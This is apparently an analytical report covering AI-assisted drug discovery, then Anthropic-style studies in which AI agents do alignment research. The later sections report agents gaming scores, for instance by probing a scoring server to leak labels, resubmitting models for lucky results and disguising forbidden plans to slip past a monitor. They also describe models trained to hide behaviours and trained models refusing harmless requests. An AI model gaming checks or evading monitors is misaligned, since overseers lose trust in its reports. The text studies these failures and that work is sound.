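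Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials in 21 countries, one with 693 patients and the other with 1,108. Both compared zasocitinib with placebo and with apremilast, an older pill that Amgen sells as Otezla. The table shows the 16-week results that Takeda reported.

| Share of patients | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin, smaller trial | 71% | 32% | 11% |
| Clear or almost clear skin, larger trial | 69% | 30% | 13% |
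| Complete clearance, smaller trial | 33% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Complete clearance, larger trial | 25% | 4% | 1% |

Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large in trials of this size. Patients on zasocitinib also had more side effects. Takeda (2026) reports adverse events in 62% of them, compared with 47% on placebo and 51% on apremilast, and serious adverse events in 3.0%, compared with under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. The most common problems were colds, other nose and throat infections, and acne.

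Another trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb sells as Sotyktu. According to Takeda's *Zasocitinib Delivered Superior Efficacy Versus Deucravacitinib in New Phase 3 Head-to-Head Results* (2026), 36.5% of 301 patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% of 303 on deucravacitinib. Because both drugs block the same enzyme, this is good evidence that the newer molecule works better at the doses tested.

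Other recent psoriasis pills have also done well. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that Icotyde, a Johnson & Johnson pill the FDA has already approved, completely cleared the skin of up to 32% of patients. Alumis, which has its own TYK2 drug, reported complete clearance in more than 40% after 24 weeks. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, but these figures suggest that zasocitinib is one of several good new pills rather than a breakthrough on its own.

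### The dispute over the label "AI-discovered"

News outlets often call zasocitinib an AI drug in headlines such as BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Graham Heap, who leads the programme at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI can massively increase the number of compounds researchers design and screen, and help them find one that fits the enzyme as well as possible.

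Nimbus is more reserved. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for a compound that the company identified in 2020. IntuitionLabs explains that Nimbus and Schrödinger started work around 2016 and relied on free energy perturbation. This method simulates the physical forces between a molecule and a protein to calculate how a small change to the molecule would affect how tightly it binds. It uses equations from physics, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data. Schrödinger's own account of its TYK2 work, in Extrapolations, also calls the software "physics-based". AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus combined machine learning with the simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nobody needed AI to find the target, because Bristol Myers Squibb was already developing its own TYK2 drug, which won approval in 2022.

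Whether the FDA has ever approved an AI drug also depends on how one classifies such drugs. On 23 September 2026, the FDA (2026) approved lirafugratinib for some patients with advanced bile duct cancer whose tumours carry changes in the FGFR2 gene. According to Elevar Therapeutics (2026), which sells the drug, tumours shrank substantially in 46% of patients, and the responses lasted a median of 11.8 months. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug and calls it the first approved medicine from its Dynamo platform, which combines laboratory experiments with computation, including machine learning. Yet IntuitionLabs, in October, and AIAIAI.FYI, in November, still counted no approved drug that AI had discovered or designed. IntuitionLabs (2026) notes that the FDA does not record whether a company used AI to find a drug, so the count depends on each source's own classification.

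| Drug | What computation contributed | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lirafugratinib (bile duct cancer) | Part of a mixed computational and laboratory platform | Already known | FDA approval in September 2026 |
| Zasocitinib (psoriasis) | Physics simulation with some machine learning | Already known | FDA reviewing; decision likely in mid-March 2027 |
| GB-0895 (severe asthma) | AI improved an antibody's grip and how long it lasts | Already known | Phase 3; main results due late 2028 to early 2029 |
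| Rentosertib (IPF) | AI ranked targets and generated the molecule | New for this disease | Phase 3; main result due after October 2029 |

The date for zasocitinib comes from pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves it, news reports will probably call it the first approved AI drug, though Nimbus itself would disagree. Descriptions of such drugs would be more useful if they stated what the software did. Only rentosertib, which has the longest wait of the drugs in the table, relied on AI to choose its target.

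### Drugs that failed

Recursion, an American company, photographs huge numbers of cells and uses machine learning to find drugs that make diseased cells look healthy. In May 2025 it ended work on REC-994, a drug for a disease that causes malformed blood vessels in the brain. Heffernan writes in *AI is finding drugs faster* that the long-term Phase 2 results could not be distinguished from the natural course of the disease. Santoro (2026) describes this as an early sign of benefit that failed to hold, which is also the main risk for rentosertib. Recursion also stopped developing REC-2282 that month because the drug shrank few tumours.

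In August 2025, Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921, a leukaemia drug, because it seemed to have contributed to two deaths in a Phase 1 trial. Schrödinger's software also helped design zasocitinib, so anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should count SGR-2921 as a failure.

Verge Genomics used AI to find a new approach to ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that the resulting drug, VRG50635, did not get beyond an early trial.

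Most drugs fail, so a handful of failures is no evidence that drugs designed with AI do worse than others. Development of two of these four drugs stopped after Phase 2 because they did not help patients enough. Drugs designed without AI usually fail at that stage too.

### Success rates by phase

Several organisations have calculated how often AI drugs pass each phase, and their figures for Phase 2 range from 19.5% to 45%.

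Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published the earliest well-known analysis in 2024. It covered companies founded around AI, which Meier, Markey and van Langen, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, call "AI-native" biotechs. About two dozen of these companies' molecules had completed Phase 1, and 80% to 90% had succeeded. The success rate in Phase 2 was about 40%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports the same percentages from the data company PitchBook, which mentions only ten completed trials. If the 40% means four successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

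Commentators have described that 40% both as no better than usual and as a clear improvement, because they used different benchmarks. Jayatunga and colleagues compared it with past industry rates of about 40%, while PitchBook compared it with a current average of 29%.

The best comparison so far comes from IQVIA. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Matching the companies matters because small companies choose different projects from large ones, and a company with only one drug may keep developing it after a weak result that a larger company would treat as a failure. IQVIA also checked that each programme had used AI. Most had used it to design a molecule for a known target, fewer to find the target, and a few for both.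 Others had used it to choose the disease or the patients.

Over the latest three years, 75% of IQVIA's AI-enabled programmes passed Phase 1, well above the comparison group. The two groups did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few AI-enabled programmes had reached Phase 3 to analyse. Roland finds the Phase 2 result encouraging, because if AI were only helping weak drugs pass Phase 1, more of them should fail in Phase 2. His reasoning is fair, but he describes the AI-enabled group as relatively small and does not give its size. Success rates across the whole industry did not change.

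The most favourable figure appeared in November 2026, when PYMNTS reported that 45% of drugs at AI-native biotechs advance beyond Phase 2, compared with 29% industrywide. According to Heffernan, the consultancy Oliver Wyman calculated the 45% from 46 programmes, about half of which were still running, and the 29% is a trade association's average for all drugs, published by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization. So the comparison is between a small group of mostly young companies and an industry with a different mix of diseases, company sizes and types of drug.

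If the 45% refers to the 23 or so programmes that had finished, about ten succeeded. A true rate from about 23% to 66% could easily produce that result, and this range includes 29%. Counting unfinished programmes in the total would also roughly halve the success rate, from 43% (ten of 23) to 22% (ten of 46).

Such choices may explain part of the gap between Oliver Wyman's figure and the lowest one. Heffernan cites a census, published in *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, of 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials by March 2026. Their success rates were 77.8% in Phase 1 and 19.5% in Phase 2. More than half were cancer drugs, which succeed less often than average in Phase 2, whether or not AI is used to design them.

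| Analysis | What it counted | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | Molecules from AI-native biotechs | 80–90% | About 40% | Past industry averages |
| IQVIA | Programmes at small companies with confirmed use of AI | 75% | Similar to comparison group | Other programmes at small companies |
| *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 129 AI-enabled drugs, 57% for cancer | 77.8% | 19.5% | None cited |
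| Oliver Wyman | 46 Phase 2 programmes, about half unfinished | Not covered | 45% | Industry average of 29% |

The Phase 1 results are fairly consistent. They are also plausible, because how well people tolerate a drug and how their bodies absorb and remove it depend heavily on the molecule's chemistry. PitchBook suggests that better choice of targets may explain the results, but better targets should mostly improve results in Phase 2, where the evidence for an advantage is weak. Even Insilico's scientists write that AI-discovered drugs have failed in Phase 2 about as often as others.

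### What a higher Phase 2 rate would be worth

An increase from 29% to 45% would be very valuable if it were real. For example, 100 drugs might enter Phase 1 and have the average success rates given earlier for Phase 1, Phase 3 and the regulator's review.

With 29% in Phase 2: 100 × 0.47 × 0.29 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 6.9 approvals

With 45% in Phase 2: 100 × 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 10.7 approvals

Raising the Phase 2 success rate from 29% to 45% would multiply the overall success rate by about 1.55 (0.45/0.29), as long as the other phases' success rates stayed the same. But if the extra drugs that got through Phase 2 were mostly weak, more would fail in Phase 3, and a fall in that phase's success rate from 55% to about 35% would cancel the whole gain.

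The next calculation shows how many drugs it would take to confirm such an improvement. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and accept a 5% chance of seeing one where none exists (the significance level). For two groups of equal size with success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With rates of 0.45 and 0.29, the expression in square brackets is 0.453 and the squared difference is 0.0256, which gives n ≈ 139. So about 140 AI-designed drugs and 140 comparable other drugs would have to finish Phase 2.

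Oliver Wyman's data include about 23 finished programmes. The 129 drugs in the cancer journal's census would be too few even if they all completed Phase 2. Researchers would need only about 67 AI drugs if they treated the industry's 29% as exactly known, but they would again be comparing AI companies with a very different group. If the true improvement were half as large, from 29% to 37%, each group would need about 540 drugs.

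### Whether finding molecules was ever the problem

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a perspective by a team under Andreas Bender, argues that companies have mostly applied AI to a part of the process that was not holding them back. It appeared in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026. Shaywitz, a co-author, summarises the argument in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026).

The team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and chance of success at different stages of development. A higher chance of success in clinical trials, especially around Phase 2, made the most difference. Much AI work nevertheless aims to find ligands, molecules that bind to a target, because there are plenty of data to learn from. But a drug also has to reach the right tissue in the right amount, avoid affecting other proteins, cause tolerable side effects and change the course of the disease. Public databases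 list more than a million known ligands, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. If a shortage of ligands were the main obstacle, there would probably be far more drugs by now.

The deeper difficulty is that researchers train and test their models on substitutes for the outcomes they want to predict. A compound may work on one type of cell at one concentration and still fail in patients. More data from the same experiment only give a more precise measurement of how those cells respond. Even a model that predicts well is of little use unless it changes a decision, such as which compound to advance or which weak project to stop.

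Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro, largely agrees. She compares drugs to keys and says the industry has become good at making keys, but often for the wrong locks. In the 2024 pipeline, 37 popular targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairs. Santoro adds that a Phase 1 study costs about $4 million on average, a Phase 2 study $13 million and a Phase 3 trial $20 million or much more, so most of the measured benefit of AI has come at the cheapest stage.

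Feng Ren, Insilico's co-chief executive, concedes that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, but says the main reason is that too few have completed late-stage development. The sample-size calculation supports this, at least as an explanation for the lack of proof. Insilico also emphasises volume. In October 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) said it had identified 11 new development candidates for its own pipeline in ten months. More candidates mean more chances of success, if the company can afford the trials. Koller would reply that working faster on poorly understood biology mostly produces failures sooner.

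Zasocitinib is stronger evidence that a better molecule can matter a great deal to patients, even though it cannot help with a disease whose biology nobody understands. It acts on the same protein as deucravacitinib, but more than two and a half times as many patients ended up with clear skin. In a review of the evidence, Koller also accepts that some drugs fail in Phase 2 because too little of the drug reaches its target, which is a problem with the molecule.

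Some companies also use AI to find targets, the step that the critics consider most important. PandaOmics chose rentosertib's target, and Koller's company looks for disease mechanisms in human data. The perspective's criticism is a well-founded description of where most of the effort has gone, since even IQVIA's group consists mainly of new molecules for known targets, but it is weaker as a forecast. If rentosertib succeeds in Phase 3, AI will have helped to pick a good target at least once. A failure would be weak evidence against AI's ability to choose targets, because most drugs for this disease fail.

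Neither side expects computers to replace the trials soon. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of molecules, told an audience in Shanghai that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. He added that he would not be surprised if Phase 3 results became predictable within five years. He did not explain how, and testing such a model would require many completed trials.

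### When trials could test reasoning models

Nearly all these drugs predate the reasoning models and agents behind the recent results in mathematics. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020. Rentosertib had finished Phase 1 before Ren and colleagues published their 2024 paper. The 24 or so molecules that Jayatunga and colleagues studied are even older. They came from specialised software that ranks targets, simulates binding or generates chemical structures. Like AlphaFold, this software is a tool that researchers use rather than an agent.

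Woody Sherman, chief innovation officer of the drug company PsiThera, argues in *Beyond Language* (2026) that it is a mistake to treat "AI in drug discovery" as one thing. He separates language-based AI, which helps teams organise information, automate tasks and generate ideas, from the different kind of AI that he thinks drug design needs. The two are starting to be used together. LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026) describes how Nimbus, which began with physics-based design, now also uses coding agents and scientific assistants. Trial results for older drugs, good or bad, are weak evidence of what such combinations can do.

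A team that began using reasoning models to look for a new drug target in January 2025, a few months after the first ones became publicly available, would complete Phase 1 in roughly mid-2027. This assumes it worked as fast as Insilico did on rentosertib, which took 30 months from the start of the target search to the end of the first human tests. With the average durations given earlier, Phase 2 would end in early 2031, Phase 3 in mid-2034 and the regulator's review in late 2035. A small, short Phase 2a trial like rentosertib's could give a first hint by about 2029 of whether the drug works.

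Existing drugs offer a quicker test. When an agent suggests a new use for a medicine doctors already prescribe, as Robin did with the glaucoma drug ripasudil, researchers may be able to skip most of Phase 1. A Phase 2 trial that started in 2027 could report before 2030. It would test whether the agent's explanation of the disease was right, which is the critics' main question, but not whether AI can design a better molecule.

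Even if AI agents produce many drug candidates, measuring a reliable success rate will take longer than getting a result for a single drug. Suppose companies using reasoning models have nominated 200 candidates by the end of 2027, and all of them enter human trials within a year. If three quarters pass Phase 1, about 150 will go on to Phase 2, slightly more than the 140 needed for a reliable rate. At average speed, the last of those trials would finish in late 2034. The results would measure how good the AI of 2027 was at finding drugs, but companies will probably have replaced those models several times by then.

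## Experiments in which AI does alignment research

Drug developers will need until the 2030s to measure how well reasoning models find drugs, but alignment researchers can often test a new training method on a small model within an hour or two. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies that made use of this speed. In each, it gave teams of AI agents, which it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), a problem with a numerical score and compared their results with those of human researchers. The problem in the April study was how to train a strong model with only a weak model as its teacher, and in the August study it was how to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour.

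### A weak teacher and a strong student

Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of the problem of training AI systems whose answers people cannot reliably judge. A weak model stands in for the human teacher and labels a set of examples, with some mistakes. Researchers then try to train a stronger model on those labels so that it outperforms its teacher. This is possible because the stronger model may already have most of the ability it needs and only has to learn which task to apply it to.

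Wen and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and a student with 4 billion. In the main task, the models saw two chatbot answers and had to predict which one people preferred. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on a held-out test, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test right, the ceiling is 80%, and a student trained on the teacher's labels gets 76%. The PGR is (76 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.8. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

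Researchers need the correct labels to calculate a PGR, and they would not have those labels if a model were beyond human judgement. They would have to develop a method on problems with known answers and hope that it also worked on the rest.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best PGR was 0.23. The team then started nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an isolated workspace without the correct labels and sent its predictions to a remote server that returned the PGR. The agents shared findings on a forum and could copy each other's code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, which cost about $18,000.

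The agents had some advantages over the two researchers. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' time. They also tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, which Wen and colleagues admit effectively turned the test set into a validation set, the data used to choose between methods. The best score may therefore be partly due to luck, but luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

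The agents cost roughly as much as people and scored much better. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, 112 hours of human work would cost $16,800, not counting computing.

The agents used some methods that the authors would not have tried. In one, which scored 0.75, the agent used the strong model's internal representations to check whether similar examples had the same label from the teacher. It then trained the student on the half of the data where the labels best matched those of similar examples. Wen and colleagues say they had expected many of the agents' successful approaches to fail.

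People still influenced the result by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without this, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and their score, though almost triple the human one, fell well short of 0.97. More detailed guidance made the results worse. Agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did less well than agents that could decide when to run a small preliminary experiment.

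### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

To test whether the methods depended on the quirks of one dataset, the team applied two of the best methods from the chat task to two new tasks: judging whether answers to mathematics problems were right and whether computer programs were correct. The team could adjust the settings but not the methods.

The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still about double the best human-tuned one. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. The agents had not optimised the first method on either task, so its scores are the study's best evidence that agents can beat human alignment researchers on a narrow problem.

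The team also tried a method in the system that Anthropic uses to train its products. Applied to Claude Sonnet 4, it improved predictions of which answers people find helpful by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report, it was one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. Nobody has reported whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a large model.

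The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.
- In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also grouped programs by which model had probably written them, since some models were right more often than others.
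- On the scoring server, agents changed one prediction, left the others as they were and checked whether the PGR rose. This revealed the correct label.
- Some agents trained the same method many times with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result.

None of the authors had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The team used only the chat task for the main experiment because agents could solve the other two without learning from the teacher. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and coding also worked on harder test questions meant to differ from the training data, because those questions contained the same patterns, so testing on them did not expose those shortcuts.

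### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the August study, gave agents a more practical job. Chen and colleagues chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure. For each one, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

The table shows how far the best AI method and the best human idea moved the model from its original score towards a perfect one. The percentages come from an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Human researchers submitted ideas for only seven of the failures. Only the human column includes ideas that damaged the model's other abilities.

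| Failure | What the model does | Best AI method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Agrees to a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
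| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | None submitted |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | None submitted |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | None submitted |
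| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

In each project, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others, based on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the survey and the current ranking of methods, chose an idea and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. An AI monitor read the agent's code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see. The agent then started again. Most projects produced between 150 and 220 methods.

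Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that it covered. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method covers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.63, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.43. If any share was zero or negative, the overall score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving some benchmarks and neglecting another.

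Methods developed on a single benchmark transferred poorly to others. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method covered 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods made almost no difference on average to other benchmarks that the teams had not worked on.

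### How well the fixes held up

The researchers kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. On all ten, the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model. The selected methods also improved models with 1.8 to 4.7 times as many parameters.

The researchers then ran audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI system provokes another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure. This is a stronger test than the hidden benchmarks, because the researchers had used those benchmarks to choose among the leading methods.

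The size of the improvement varied, however. For prompt injection, the winning method cut the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to the safest rating. For deception, the winning method cut the score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, or 28% of the way, although it had covered 82% of the distance on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did just as well in the audit as the winner, so for this failure, at least, further gains on the benchmarks brought little improvement in the audit.

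The study's check for lost abilities was also lenient. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, with 200 or 300 questions each, and rejected a method only if the loss was statistically clear. A model could lose as much as 11 to 13 points and still pass. All ten winning methods made the model somewhat worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The earlier version of the paper stated that the methods preserved general capability, while the current one says they "largely" do.

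Larger models showed the same tension between safety and usefulness. Teams of twelve agents spent a week on each of two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten failures at once. On the smaller model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the model it produced refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods the researchers rejected for the smaller model, 69 had this fault.

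### The comparison with 28 researchers

The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures for which researchers submitted ideas. The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented.

But the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents could try again after every result. The fairest comparison would therefore be with the agents' first attempts, which did much worse. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. They did so immediately only for reward hacking, where every human idea scored zero. All four human ideas for social bias also scored zero, but five agents working in parallel needed 6.7 hours to score above zero. Human researchers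 with the same feedback might also have improved a great deal.

The AI's score also includes some luck because it is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and the error in each measurement had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. An error of that size could explain nearly all of the 14-point lead on deception, but not the difference between 67% and 10% on jailbreaks. The real size of the error is unknown and probably differs between benchmarks.

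In its announcement, Anthropic contrasts 85% for the AI on deception with 20% for people. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several projects, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea reached 68%. It used much the same approach as the winning AI method, which was to train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure. On deception, the agents found a better version of an idea that an experienced researcher had also proposed.

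The human results cover only the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, so they do not show whether the AI's methods would also beat the human ones on the hidden benchmarks or in the audits.

An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and a human researcher $150, but the total costs are proportionally closer. Excluding graphics processors, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and one researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200. For that money, the agents produced well over a hundred tested methods, compared with one untested idea from the researcher.

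Human ideas did not help the agents either. Chen and colleagues started 30 projects from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. In another test, on jailbreaks, teams that began with five different human ideas explored more widely at first but soon converged on one kind of method. All the agents could read the published literature, so these results show only that an expert's suggestion added nothing beyond what was available there.

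People seem to matter more when no score exists yet. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes experiments in which agents and people created new benchmarks, and human researchers were still pivotal in coming up with the ideas. This fits the August result, where much of the human judgement went into choosing the failures, checking the benchmarks by hand and defining the score. Chen and colleagues did all of this before the agents started.

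### A test on Claude Opus 4.8

The April attempt to improve Claude Sonnet 4 had failed, so the August study's second test on one of Anthropic's own models was important. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

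This is the closest either study comes to the situation people worry about, in which one generation of models has to align the next. But the agent optimised its data against Petri audits, and the researchers measured the result with the same kind of audit. Petri had been the independent test in the experiments on small models, while this experiment had no independent test, so some of the 65% may be specific to this kind of audit. Anthropic's full training also has to address many problems besides the ten in the study.

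### Cheating in the August study

After the experiments on the ten failures, AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent reasoned that this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get past the monitor. Some runs belong to more than one group. Only one cheating run reached the top three in its ranking, and none produced a method that the researchers reported.

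The true rate may be higher, because the monitors could have missed some cheating. They relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, and Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Still, the few cases the monitors caught do less damage here than in April, because the agents could not reach the hidden data and a method needed more than a high score to be reported as a success.

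### Questions without a score

In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents had a specific score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the August agents, two research questions without a score. The questions came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One, from a team that included members of the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data unlike what it has seen before.

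Each agent had six days, graphics processors, internet access and $3,000 to spend on AI models. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with. But the agents abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests and stuck with poor ones. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, often for the same reasons that human reviewers later gave, it added caveats instead of changing the research. It finished with almost two thirds of its budget for AI models unspent.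 David Africa, who reviewed the paper, called its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

The agents did not cheat in any significant way, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One negative result interested the authors. Training a model on harmful advice can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but an agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

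Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. However, a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems, so the failure was not limited to one model. Newer models may do better than these mid-2026 ones. In the August study, Opus 4.8 could find a better way to reduce deception when a benchmark measured its progress, but here it could not work out on its own what would count as a good answer to a question about personas.

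### Finding hidden flaws

Alignment researchers also need to discover problems that nobody has described to them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do this. The team, mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a country, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

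With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool used another model to write many different opening passages, which the suspect model then continued as plain text instead of responding as a chat assistant.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. With the best tool, it identified more than 80% of the flaws in models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models had been trained more strongly against confessing. This is discouraging because a capable model hiding a flaw would presumably not confess either.

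When the agent could read reports from Petri's standard audits, its overall success rate was 30.9%, slightly below its rate without them. Those audits concentrated on a narrow set of situations, many of them opportunities for sabotage. Chen and colleagues had instead given Petri instructions that described each failure they wanted to measure. An automated audit that measures known problems well can therefore still be a poor way to find unknown ones.

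### Looking inside models

Several groups have tested agents on parts of interpretability research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as text in Portuguese. Agents had to find the best match for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 features of a Google model. For each measure, the table compares the best result from ten agents with the result for features that experts had selected.

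| Measure | Best agent | Expert selection |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence: how strongly the feature responds to the concept compared with other features | 75.35 | 100 |
| Selectivity: whether it responds to the concept and not to similar texts | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering: whether strengthening it makes the model express the concept | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | 65.82 | 85.56 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that accompany a concept but much worse at finding features that influence what the model writes. The second skill is often the important one for safety work. A feature that is active whenever a model lies may be useful as a warning, but changing it will not necessarily make the model honest. Tan and colleagues also found that the agents designed sensible comparisons but often misread the measurements.

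Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether agents can repeat published interpretability work, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They took six analyses in which human researchers had worked out what the parts of a circuit do. A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together perform a task. They gave the list of components to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1, which ran its own experiments to explain them. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well.

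The match was less impressive on closer inspection. The agent appeared to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A model that read a fixed set of experimental results, without choosing any experiments, did about as well. In a few cases, though, the agent seems to have been more accurate than the human researchers. One paper had described a component as attending to the previous word, but in a larger test that word received the most attention only 42% of the time. Scoring the agent against the published answer would have counted its disagreement as an error.

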